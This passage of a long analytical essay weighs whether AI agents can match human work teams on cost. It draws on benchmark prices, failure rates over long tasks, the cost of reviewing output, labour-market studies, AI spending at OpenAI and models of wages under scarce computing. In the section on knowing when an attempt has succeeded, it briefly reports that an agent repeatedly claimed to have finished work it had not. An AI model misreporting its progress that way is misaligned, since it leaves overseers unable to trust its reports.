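But the best results on WorkBench became only slightly more expensive. Claude Fable 5, which came top, cost $0.355 per task, compared with $0.307 for GPT-4-turbo, an old model that completed far fewer tasks. WorkBench allows at most 20 steps per task, which leaves little room for costs to rise, even with a model that tends to work for a long time. The science questions that Gundlach and colleagues used have no such limit, so a model can reason about each question for as long as its developer allows.

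Fable 5's $0.355 would pay for about 13 seconds of a software team member's time at $100 an hour. Computing costs hardly matter on such small jobs, even for the best model, but the last few successes are relatively expensive. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 95.5% of the tasks for $0.076 each, while Fable 5 completed 97.7%, so using Fable 5 instead for every task would cost about $13 for each extra success.

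### The ARC-AGI cost curve

An older benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, shows how quickly an ability can go from very expensive to cheap. Each puzzle gives a few examples of coloured grids being transformed, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 87.5% of the puzzles, at about $4,500 each. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a person costs $0.30 to $0.60 per puzzle, so o3 cost between 7,500 and 15,000 times as much as a person.

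A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5% of the puzzles for $11.64 each, about 390 times less than o3's record run. Vahdati and colleagues warn that most of this fall probably did not come from more efficient reasoning. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 had solved 75.7% for $26 each. For its record score, it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, which added 12 percentage points but cost about 175 times as much.

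By February 2026, according to the same survey, Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved 84.7% of the puzzles for $0.17 each. That is a higher score than o3 achieved with six attempts, at about 1/150 of its $26 price, and it is also below the estimated human cost. This result contradicts the survey's conclusion that AI needs 10 to 100 times the human cost for comparable results, although some of the improvement may come from developers training models on similar puzzles.

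Costs were high again on ARC-AGI-2, a harder test that requires more steps of reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved only 33.6% of the puzzles. The leading system, Gemini 3 Deep Think, solved 84.6% but cost $13.62 per puzzle. Whether AI looks cheap or expensive therefore depends on whether it is judged by the older test or the newest one.

### Prices that may not last

All these comparisons use the prices that AI companies charge, which may be lower than the full cost of the service. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) quotes May Habib, head of the AI company Writer, who expects developers to raise their prices as they go public. The investor Tunguz found that OpenAI's prices for its leading models had already risen again after falling, with GPT-5.5 at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. Google had also raised its prices, though Anthropic had cut them for its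 most powerful models.

If developers are subsidising their customers, true cost ratios are higher than the measured ones. Models that anyone can download help test this, because many companies can run the same model and competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips and electricity. Among the best-value downloadable models, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on both the science and the mathematics tests. Among all the best-value models, including those that only their developers can run, it fell by a factor of 5.3 in science and 11.7 in mathematics. Subsidies or shrinking profit margins may explain some of the fall, but not most of it. After also allowing for cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold annual fall to algorithmic progress.

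### How long high costs would delay parity

Ord accepts that an ability too expensive at first will become cheaper, so the practical question is how long a firm would have to wait. In a related argument, he claims that training models to reason for longer leaves their users with permanently higher bills. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

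Suppose a future model could do the software team's year of work, but the computation cost $20 million, ten times as much as the team. If the price of that ability fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the computation would cost no more than the team after 12 to 17 months. Each further tenfold increase in the starting cost would add about the same delay, so a model that started at a hundred times the team's cost would take two to three years.

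High costs would become a lasting barrier only if prices stopped falling, most likely because of a resource limit. Even if chips stopped getting cheaper, the threefold annual gain from algorithms would continue for some time. That rate would close a tenfold cost gap in about two years. But if scarcity tripled chip prices every year, the gap would not close, because the gain from algorithms would only cancel the increase.

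## The cost of failures, checking and supervision

A firm that buys AI work pays for computing and for checking whether each attempt succeeded. A mistake that nobody catches can cost more than the work was worth. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore counts failed attempts, recovery and review effort in the cost of each success. These extra costs could make AI more expensive than people even where computing is cheap.

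### The cost of an accepted result

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the cost-of-pass as the computing cost per success, which is infinite if the model never succeeds. The cost of checking every attempt and the damage from errors that the checks miss must be added to it.

Suppose each attempt costs A in computing and V to check. It succeeds with probability p, and the checker accepts every good result but also misses a share m of the bad ones. The firm then accepts a share a = p + m(1 − p) of all attempts. If each bad result it accepts does damage D, an accepted result costs on average

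(A + V)/a + D × m(1 − p)/a.

When the checker misses nothing, this becomes (A + V)/p.

A job might take one of the software team's programmers ten hours at $100 an hour, or $1,000. An agent's attempt costs $30 in computing and $100 to check, and half the attempts succeed. If the firm retries until a result passes, the job costs $260 on average with a perfect checker. If the checker misses one bad result in ten, computing and checking fall to $236, because the firm accepts some bad results instead of trying again. About 9% of accepted results are then bad. If each does $5,000 of damage, they add an average of $455 per job, for a total of $691. At $8,400 of damage each, the agent would cost as much as a programmer who never made mistakes.

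*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) counts only the errors that AI adds to those programmers already make. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. That time may have little to do with the computing bill. Overwriting a file can take no more tokens than reading it, which is why *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) records risk separately from tokens and money.

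### Longer tasks fail more often

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) gives the simplest account of how success falls with task length. He suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person one day, it then has a 25% chance of completing one that takes two days. This would happen if a long task consisted of many steps and failing any one of them meant failing the task.

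The 50% time horizon, h, is then the agent's half-life, and its chance of finishing a task of length T is 2^(−T/h). Let c be the computing cost of an attempt per hour of human work, and w the human wage. Repeated attempts cost cT × 2^(T/h) per success, while a person costs wT. AI is dearer on tasks longer than

T = h × log₂(w/c).

With a cost ratio of 3%, the limit is about five half-lives. If the half-life is 27 hours, that is 137 hours, or about three and a half working weeks. At that length, the agent needs 33 attempts for each success. This is only an illustration, because the 3% comes from older models and easier tasks than the 27-hour half-life.

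Halving the price of computing adds only one half-life, or 27 hours, to the limit, whereas doubling the half-life doubles the limit. For an agent with a 27-hour half-life to do a person's 2,000-hour working year as a single task, the price of computing would have to fall by a factor of about 600 billion billion. If the half-life instead kept doubling every 3.6 months, the limit would reach 2,000 hours in about 14 months at today's computing prices.

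If reviewing each attempt costs 20% of what a person would charge for the work, the limit falls from 137 hours to 57. Even if computing were free, the limit would rise only to 63 hours.

### Failures that repeat

The formula treats attempts as independent, but agents often fail the same task again. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent (Nguyen and Fithian, cited in Zhao, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026). Repeated runs face the same task difficulty and can also share a prompt template or stored data (*Measuring the Unmeasurable*, 2026). In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, newer models' failures on one category of task recurred across three attempts.

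If failures repeat, a firm should give up early and hand the job to a person. Trying AI once and using a person if it fails costs A + V + (1 − p)W, where W is the person's price. This is cheaper than starting with the person whenever p is greater than (A + V)/W, the same condition under which repeated attempts are cheaper than a person. The 137-hour limit therefore does not change, but the savings on shorter tasks shrink. On a 27-hour task with free checking, AI would cost 6% of the human price if failures were independent. If every failure repeated, the firm would spend 3% of that price on computing and still need a person for half the jobs, so it would pay 53% in total.

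*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's comparison of AI with professionals, includes a similar calculation. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review AI's version. OpenAI had said that AI could do such tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts. With review and repairs included, Lijo reports, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. GPT-5 is now old, but even a model that never failed would make the work only 3.6 times faster unless its output also became quicker to review.

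### Saving partial progress

A firm could keep some of the work from a failed attempt by splitting the 137-hour task into five pieces of about 27 hours and checking each piece before starting the next. Each piece would take two attempts on average, so computing would cost 6% of the human price, instead of 100% for the undivided task. If reviewing each attempt cost 20% of the human price of the work reviewed, the total would be 46%, compared with more than seven times the human price without the split.

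Splitting a task may also make agents more accurate. Zhao gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, chains of arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next step. When the task had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same steps formed the first half of a 48-step task, it got them all right in only 573. When the model started afresh at step 25 with the correct value supplied, its error rate returned to that of the short task.

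This task was artificial, and the restart depended on knowing the right answer halfway through. The software team often doesn't know it, because a bad design choice can take months to cause problems.

### If the failure rate falls during a task

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that his assumption of a constant failure rate was probably wrong. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change during a task. The chance of success is then 2^(−(T/h)^k), where T is the task's length and h is the length at which the chance of success is 50%. The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task proceeds when k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI and 0.37 for people, so people's success falls more slowly on very long tasks.

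The longest task on which AI is cheaper becomes h × (log₂(w/c))^(1/k). The table gives this limit in human hours for a half-life of 27 hours and computing that costs 3% of the human price. The last row uses the share of time that reviews took in *GDPval*.

| Review of each attempt, as a share of the human price | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 137 | 403 |
| 10% | 79 | 163 |
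| 20% | 57 | 94 |
| 27% | 47 | 68 |

The gentler curve nearly triples the limit when checking is free, but raises it by less than 50% when reviews take as long as they did in *GDPval*.

For a given half-life, a failure rate that falls during a task also makes short tasks less reliable than a constant rate would. With a 27-hour half-life, an agent would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 23 minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only up to about a minute and a half on the Weibull curve. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain, although much useful work needs that level of reliability. Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out that this makes 80% reliability harder to reach on a randomly chosen task than on a typical one. A firm faces the harder standard because it has to deal with whatever tasks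 arrive.

The gentler curve could arise without agents becoming less likely to fail as they work. Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, would produce the same curve. Zhao proves that success rates at different task lengths cannot show which explanation is right, and finds no evidence in METR's repeated runs that the failure rate falls during a task. If the mixture explains the curve, the limits in the table still show when a first attempt is worthwhile, but retries would help less than the curve implies.

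### The forum cost models

In February 2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum combined the half-life with the price of running agents. The agent in this model had a half-life of five hours and took 80 steps per hour of human work, at $0.22 a step. A person cost $150 an hour. Including some human oversight, the agent cost about a third as much as a person on a four-hour task, 1.4 times as much on a 16-hour task and 40 times as much on a 40-hour task.

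The writer then switched to a Weibull curve with k at 0.7 and assumed that reviewing an attempt took 20% as long as doing the work. On these assumptions, a 40-hour task cost 6.2 times the human price, and reviews accounted for 63% of the cost. The writer expected the cost of such tasks to fall to about the human price in April 2027, when the half-life was due to reach 20 hours. METR's results passed 20 hours by November 2026. With a half-life of 27 hours and everything else unchanged, a 40-hour task in the model costs 79% of the human price and an 80-hour task costs 140%.

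These figures rest on a guess about review time and on half-lives from software tests that may not apply to other work. The writer acknowledges both problems and adds that people can often fix a failed attempt faster than they could start again. The model also treats attempts as independent, which overstates how much retries help.

The post's claim that groups of agents cannot escape the limit is weaker. In its example, one agent has a 16% chance of completing a 160-hour plan, while ten agents that each take a tenth of the plan have a 2.6% chance of all succeeding. But this assumes that none of the ten can try again. Elsewhere the post allows retries, and splitting an 80-hour task into eight checked pieces then cuts its cost from $11,741 to about $5,100.

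### Knowing when an attempt has succeeded

All of these calculations depend on someone being able to tell good work from bad. Agents are poor judges of their own work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, repeatedly signalled that it had finished when it had not. Asking a model to think again can even lead it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

Lijo models how long a human reviewer should spend on a draft. If the draft contains an error, the reviewer finds it within V minutes with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. In the main example, κ is 5 minutes, and an error takes 10 minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it but leads to a loss of 600 minutes if the reviewer misses it. The reviewer should then check for about 20 minutes if half of all drafts are wrong, and for about 9 minutes if 5% are.

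In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better model saves the reviewer time but doesn't improve the finished work until fewer than 0.85% of its drafts are wrong, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile. To be 95% confident that a model is that good, the firm would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

A reviewer who trusts the model too much, believing errors are ten times rarer than they are, can save about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra errors they miss turn this into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. If someone else has to deal with those errors, the reviewer's own records will show only the saving.

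### Human time as the limit

Catalini, Hui and Wu, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, see checking as a limit on the whole economy. The cost to automate a task falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost to verify the result falls much less, because it depends on human time and on how long people must wait for feedback. As the two costs move apart, agents can do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. The authors divide work into four zones:

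| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

For the software team, tax calculations belong in the safe industrial zone. A plan for next year's features could fall into the runaway risk zone, since an agent can write one in minutes but the firm may need a year to learn whether it was good. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect firms to use such work unchecked, because the firms keep the gains while other people bear much of the risk. They also expect a shortage of people who can check it, because people learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it in junior jobs, which AI is taking over.

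Their argument is theoretical, and it does more to limit how far AI can outperform people than to rule out AI matching them. Suppose a review takes 20% as long as the work and half of all attempts succeed. Each success would then need two reviews on average, so the software team could spend its 20,000 hours reviewing and get 50,000 hours' worth of successful work, two and a half times what it could do itself. Checking alone makes AI more expensive than people only if the reviews needed for each success take longer than doing the work.

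### Letting machines do the checking

Optimists reply that software can do much of the checking. A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, so people can trust a proof that passes even if its author is unreliable. The software team could use one to show that its product never records a debit without a matching credit. But a person still has to state the right property to prove, and no proof can show that customers want the product.

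Ordinary tests reduce the cost of human review even when they miss some failures. On a 90-hour task, an agent with a constant failure rate and a 27-hour half-life succeeds about once in ten attempts. If people reviewed every attempt, at 20% of the human price for the task each time, the total cost per success would be 2.3 times the human price. Tests that rejected 99% of the failures would leave 1.09 attempts to review per success and reduce the total to 52% of the human price.

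AI review is less certain to work, because the reviewer may share the worker's blind spots. The forum writer considers an AI checker that would normally catch 90% of failures but shares half of the worker's blind spots, and so catches 45%. If half of all attempts succeed, 35% of the results it accepts are wrong, compared with 9% if it caught 90% of failures. The writer knows of no measurement of this overlap. Catalini, Hui and Wu also warn that shared blind spots create false confidence when AI checks AI.

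An experiment by Lijo shows that AI reviewers can also fail by checking too little. One AI wrote briefs containing nine figures from company filings, and another checked them. When the reviewer had the writer's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. A firm could prevent this by requiring the reviewer to check every figure against the filings.

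### What human teams pay for supervision

Human teams also need checking, and a fair comparison has to include its cost. The software team spends $400,000 a year on its two testers and $200,000 on its head of engineering, together 30% of its budget. Programmers also spend time reviewing one another's code and fixing mistakes. Brooks's rule of thumb in *The Mythical Man-Month* was to allot a third of a software schedule to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing, including fixing the faults found. The rule dates from 1975, but it shows that writing the code can be a small part of a project.

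People also fail, but METR's human times average only successful attempts. In the results Ord discusses, people succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks and a little over 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. If a firm had to pay for two human attempts per success, the human price would double and the 137-hour limit would rise to 164. Employees who know the code and can ask colleagues for help would probably fail less often than METR's testers.

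The largest distortion comes from counting reviewers the firm already employs as an extra cost of AI. Suppose agents took over the 12,000 hours of work done by the four programmers, the designer and the technical writer. If each piece of work took two attempts, computing at 3% of the human cost per attempt would cost $72,000, and reviews at 20% of the human hours per attempt would take 4,800 hours. The testers and the head of engineering could do these reviews, because they have 6,000 hours between them and would no longer have to check people's work. The firm would then pay $872,000, including the product manager, compared with $2 million for the human team. Hiring separate reviewers would raise the total to $1.35 million.

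Both totals are well below the cost of the human team, but neither includes damage from undetected errors. They also assume that someone can divide a year's work into pieces of about 27 hours and tell whether each piece is right before the next one depends on it.

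## What studies of labour substitution find

Based on the figures for the software team, a firm could cut its costs by more than half by giving agents most of the work. Few real firms report savings close to that, in large part because a task AI can do isn't always worth automating, and automating a task rarely removes a whole job.

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a small bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients are fresh. A camera and image-recognition software could do the checking, but this would save the bakery only about $14,000 a year, far less than such a system costs to develop and maintain. Even a free system would not remove a job, because the checking takes up only three tenths of one baker's time in total, spread across all five.

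Economists call a job or task "exposed" to AI if AI might be able to do it, but they define the word differently. Svanberg and colleagues mean only that the technology might do the task. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) also requires sufficient quality, reliability and "effective cost", then judges separately whether the technology would substitute for labour. A headline about the share of work exposed to AI could therefore mean any of these things.

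### Computer vision before general models

Svanberg and colleagues searched a US government database of almost 20,000 work tasks and found 420 that involve looking at something, such as inspecting products for damage. They asked people familiar with each job how accurate a replacement would have to be, and estimated the cost of building a system that accurate and running it for five years. A firm would automate a task if the system cost less than the workers' time.

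Most of the system's cost came before it did any work. Engineering cost $1,765,000 to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it, or about $2.9 million over five years at the paper's 5% discount rate. Running it cost at most 40 cents for each hour of labour it replaced. One baker's ingredient checks are worth about $13,000 over the same five years, so a bakery would need about 220 bakers to break even, not counting the cost of data or computing.

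Svanberg and colleagues found that tasks relying on sight made up 1.6% of US pay outside farming, and that only 23% of that amount, or 0.4% of all pay, was worth automating. The share worth automating rose from 23% to 49% under "bare-bones" assumptions of free data, free computing and a small engineering team. Steady increases in the share required exponential falls in cost. They concluded that job losses from computer vision would be smaller than ordinary job turnover.

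Greater accuracy was also expensive, because by the paper's formula, halving a system's error rate takes about 320 times as much data. This is a reason to let software handle the easy cases and leave the rest to people. The 2024 paper considered only systems good enough to replace the person doing the task. A follow-up, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), treats automation as a choice between none, partial and full.

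### What changes when a firm rents a general model

Millions of customers share the development cost of a general model. Suppose a bakery with five bakers photographs 30,000 batches of ingredients a year and pays one cent per photo to have a model judge them. The bill would be $300 a year, so the task would be worth automating with five bakers instead of 220.

Svanberg and colleagues foresaw this possibility, which they called AI-as-a-service, and expected it to speed up automation. They also warned that reaching so many small, scattered tasks could take a lot of selling and coordination. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which summarises their work, predicts a disruptive phase in which firms automate the tasks already worth automating, then a slower phase in which they automate the rest only once AI is much cheaper or new business models emerge.

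General models have already made the 23% estimate out of date, and they have also changed which costs matter. The vision system was expensive to build and almost free to run, whereas an agent is cheap to start but costs more with every task, failed attempt and check. Firm size should therefore matter less than it did, and the price of computing more.

Larger firms are still more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts a fortnightly government survey in which 40.7% of firms with at least 250 staff were using AI by October 2026, compared with 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49. Someone has to connect the model to the firm's records and work out which results to trust, and a large firm can spread that effort over more work.

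### Employment in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, a large US payroll company, to track employment after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found that chatbots had not measurably changed pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark by 2024. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and could rule out average effects larger than about 2%.

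Both findings could be right. An average over all ages can hide a fall among the youngest, and a firm can stop hiring juniors without changing its current workers' pay. The American result could also be explained by technology firms cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of shocks that hit a whole firm, but not those that hit one occupation harder than another. Both studies also end before agents could do most of what they can do now.

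### A field experiment and a reversal

Experiments can isolate the effect of AI, but they usually measure output on a task rather than employment. In the field experiment that Imas and colleagues cite, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it, so a firm could get the same quality on that task from half the people. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce the very best ideas, which is a reason to keep both people. The experiment provides little evidence about the months of work needed to turn an idea into a product.

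Klarna, a Swedish payments company, tried replacing customer-service agents with an AI assistant. In 2024 it announced that the assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that the drive to cut costs had lowered quality, which the company learned only after making the change. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. This single case can't show how often such plans fail, but it shows why a count of announced replacements overstates the number that last.

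### What the heaviest users spend

AI companies use agents far more than other firms, and their spending has risen very quickly. The table shows use per researcher at OpenAI, valued at the prices it charges customers. The August figures come from OpenAI's September post. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the October median, and Udinmwen reports the highest figure.

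| Researcher | Date | Per day | Per year of 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Mid-August 2026 | Over $600 | Over $150,000 |
| 90th percentile | Mid-August 2026 | Over $7,000 | Over $1.75 million |
| Median | October 2026 | $2,400 | $600,000 |
| Heaviest users | Reported in November 2026 | Up to $23,000 | Up to $5.75 million |

The median quadrupled in about two months, which fits the estimate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Another year at that pace would take the median to almost $10 million a day, so the growth has to slow soon.

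If the ten-person software team used agents as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher did in October, the agents would cost $6 million a year, three times the team's payroll. The team would have to produce four times as much to break even.

*Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports high AI spending at companies other than OpenAI. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip company Nvidia, told Axios that his team spends far more on computing than on its staff. His remark is weak evidence about the price of replacing staff, because he leads applied deep learning, and a team that trains models needs a great deal of computing whether or not it uses agents. Landymore's other examples concern agents more directly. Uber's engineers had used up the company's 2026 AI budget by April, and some heavy users elsewhere were spending more than $150,000 a month.

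### Too expensive, or worth more than wages?

A firm's AI bill can exceed its payroll even if AI costs no more than people for the same work, because the bill also depends on how much work the firm gives to AI. In October, according to The Rundown AI, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 gives about $420 per agent workday, roughly half the $800 a day that a member of the software team costs. If half of that agent time produced nothing useful, a useful agent workday would cost about as much as a human one.

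This comparison is crude because it divides a median bill by an average running time. A few people spend far more than the median, so the true cost of an agent workday is probably higher. An agent may also do much more than a person in eight hours, or spend that time on unneeded work.

In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A team of ten that gave up four people for those three months would save one person-year of pay, while the remaining six would use $900,000 of computing at the October rate. At list prices, the trade would therefore pay for itself only if a researcher cost at least $900,000 a year. At the software team's $200,000, the savings would cover less than a quarter of the computing bill.

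List prices may also overstate what it costs OpenAI to use its own models, since it pays for the chips and electricity rather than the list price. But when computing capacity is scarce, its researchers use capacity that it could otherwise sell, so the list price is closer to the true cost. OpenAI describes computing as a constraint on research that could become more important as other constraints ease.

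The Rundown AI also reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, although it had no control group. For a company whose revenue depends on having the best model, nearly doubling the speed of research could be worth far more than its researchers' pay. If the software team doubled its output, though, the extra work would be worth about $2 million at its current costs, well short of a $6 million bill.

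The same level of agent use can therefore be worth more than wages at an AI developer and too expensive for the software team. The team would do better to buy less and use agents first for the jobs where they are cheapest and most reliable. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* argues that better models also make new work worth doing, such as fixing a process that used to need too much of a specialist's time. OpenAI profits if customers believe this, but the claim fits what its own researchers do. They are running more experiments than before, with people still setting the priorities.

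Some of the spending is probably waste. Landymore describes engineers competing over how many tokens they use, and notes that Meta bases performance reviews partly on employees' AI use. People who are rewarded for using AI will use it even when it is not worth the price. OpenAI's researchers complained to interviewers about "AI slop" and criticised agents' research judgement.

### Ordinary firms

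Most firms use AI far less than this. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the same government survey as Willison, shows the share of US businesses using AI rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The survey counts a business as a user if it used AI for anything in the previous two weeks, so the figure includes firms where one person asked a chatbot to edit an email.

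The Census Bureau, which runs the survey, has twice asked how AI affected a firm's total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, compares the answers:

| | December 2023 – February 2024 | November 2025 – February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI increased employment | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| AI reduced employment | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

AI use grew a great deal between the two rounds, but reports of any effect on jobs became slightly less common. Answers were similar across firm sizes. Information, which includes software and publishing, was the only sector where fewer than 92% of firms reported no change. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* cites a Census working paper which found that two thirds of the firms using AI mainly used it to help people with their tasks.

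*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a separate survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In this survey, 69% of firms used AI, a much higher share than in the Census figures, partly because the samples and questions differ. But nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives who used AI regularly averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. By comparison, agents at OpenAI run for about 46 hours per researcher every day.

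The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. About half of the expected productivity gain would therefore come from higher output and half from lower employment. Employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

These surveys are good evidence that AI had not replaced many workforces by early 2026, but much weaker evidence that it couldn't, because a firm that uses AI for an hour or two a week hasn't tried to replace its workers with it. The surveys also miss some of the ways jobs disappear. A firm that hired no graduates when it would otherwise have hired two may not think of AI as having reduced its headcount. In the model of Imas and colleagues, jobs vanish suddenly when rivals with no human staff drive firms out of business, and later surveys would miss those losses because the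 closed firms can't respond.

Executives' forecasts also warrant some caution, because most of the executives surveyed barely used the technology, and agents have improved greatly since then. But executives decide whom to hire, so for the next year or two their plans may matter more than what agents could do.

### Scarce computing and human wages

The studies so far concern AI that is worse than people at much of the work people do. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) instead asks what would happen to workers if AI could do all work while computing power remained limited.

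In his model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is L + Q/α. L is the human labour assigned to it, Q is the computing assigned to it, and α is the computing needed to do what a person does in one unit of time. AGI exists once α is finite for every kind of work. It can still be enormous. A system that matched the best therapist might need so much computing that nobody would run it, and it would count as AGI all the same. In a published response, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise him for defining AGI in economic terms. (Neil Thompson also co-wrote the computer vision study.)

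Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at the same level without limiting growth. As computing power grows, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

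No bottleneck work can be left to people alone, because the number of people is roughly fixed. If only people could run the power stations, for example, the supply of electricity would soon limit what all the new computers could do. AI therefore has to do that work too, and the computing it uses sets the value of the people working beside it. The principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo developed to explain trade, holds that both sides gain when each concentrates on what it gives up least to do, even if one side is better at everything. Restrepo points out that sharing the work is consistent with this principle, which never required both sides to specialise completely.

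Wages then equal the value of the computing needed to replace the worker. Wages for supplementary work that is not automated are below that value, because otherwise automating the work would be profitable. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that computing might go to problems such as fusion energy or defence against asteroids, "leaving large parts of the labor market unchanged".

### An example with two tasks

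Suppose an economy makes one product, which sells for $100 and needs five units of coding and one of customer support. A person can do one unit of either in an hour. AI running on one chip can do ten units of coding or two of support in an hour, so it is faster at both. The economy has 100 hours of human labour and 100 chip-hours.

With chips alone, each product takes half a chip-hour of coding and half a chip-hour of support, so the economy makes 100 products. If people do support, they all have work and handle 100 units of support. This saves 50 chip-hours, enough for another 50 products. An hour of human support is worth $50, the value of the half chip-hour it saves. An hour of human coding would save only a tenth of a chip-hour, worth $10, so people leave coding to AI.

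The table shows how the result changes with the supply of chips and the quality of the AI, assuming that the product's price stays at $100 and that competition sets wages and payments for chips equal to what people and chips add to output.

| | Products | Human wage per hour | People's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 16.7 | $17 | 100% |
| 100 chip-hours | 150 | $50 | 33% |
| 10,000 chip-hours | 10,050 | $50 | 0.5% |
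| 100 chip-hours, AI twice as good at coding | 200 | $67 | 33% |
| 100 chip-hours, AI twice as good at support | 167 | $33 | 20% |

In the second row, AI does a unit of support for $50, the same as a person, and a unit of coding for $10. It still hasn't replaced anybody, and wages are three times what they were without it. Adding more chips doesn't lower the wage, but people's share of income falls towards zero, as Restrepo predicts. Better AI can raise or lower wages. When it improves at coding, chips become more valuable, and so does the human labour that frees them. Wages fall when it improves at support, because each person then saves less computing.

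The rows with 100 chip-hours are closer to the present than the row with 10,000. Restrepo uses estimates of about 10²¹ operations a second for the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. If AI needed as much computation as a brain, the world's computers could match only 1,000 to 100,000 people. The number could be much higher, because AI may need far less computation than a brain for many jobs and the supply of chips keeps growing.

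In the example, people keep their jobs only if they accept being paid what the work is worth. If nobody would work for less than $60 an hour, AI would use 100 chip-hours to do all the support work, and output would fall from 150 products to 100. The example also leaves out the cost of checking AI's work, which would favour people if included, and the cost of coordinating people with AI, which might not.

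It also assumes that anyone can move from coding to support. Restrepo's model allows for people with narrower skills, who can do much worse. A programmer who could only code would earn $10 an hour alongside the AI, down from $17 before it existed, even though the economy would produce nine times as much.

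## Limits on chips, electricity, data and money

Restrepo models what happens to wages when computing is scarce. The sceptics' fourth premise is that computing will stay too scarce for AI to match organised teams, because chips, electricity, data or money will run short first.

A shortage could stop developers from training better models, or it could limit how many copies of a finished model people can run. If models stopped improving before any could do the ten-person software team's work, they would never reach parity with the team. If only the number of copies were limited, some firms could replace their teams while others were outbid for the chips.

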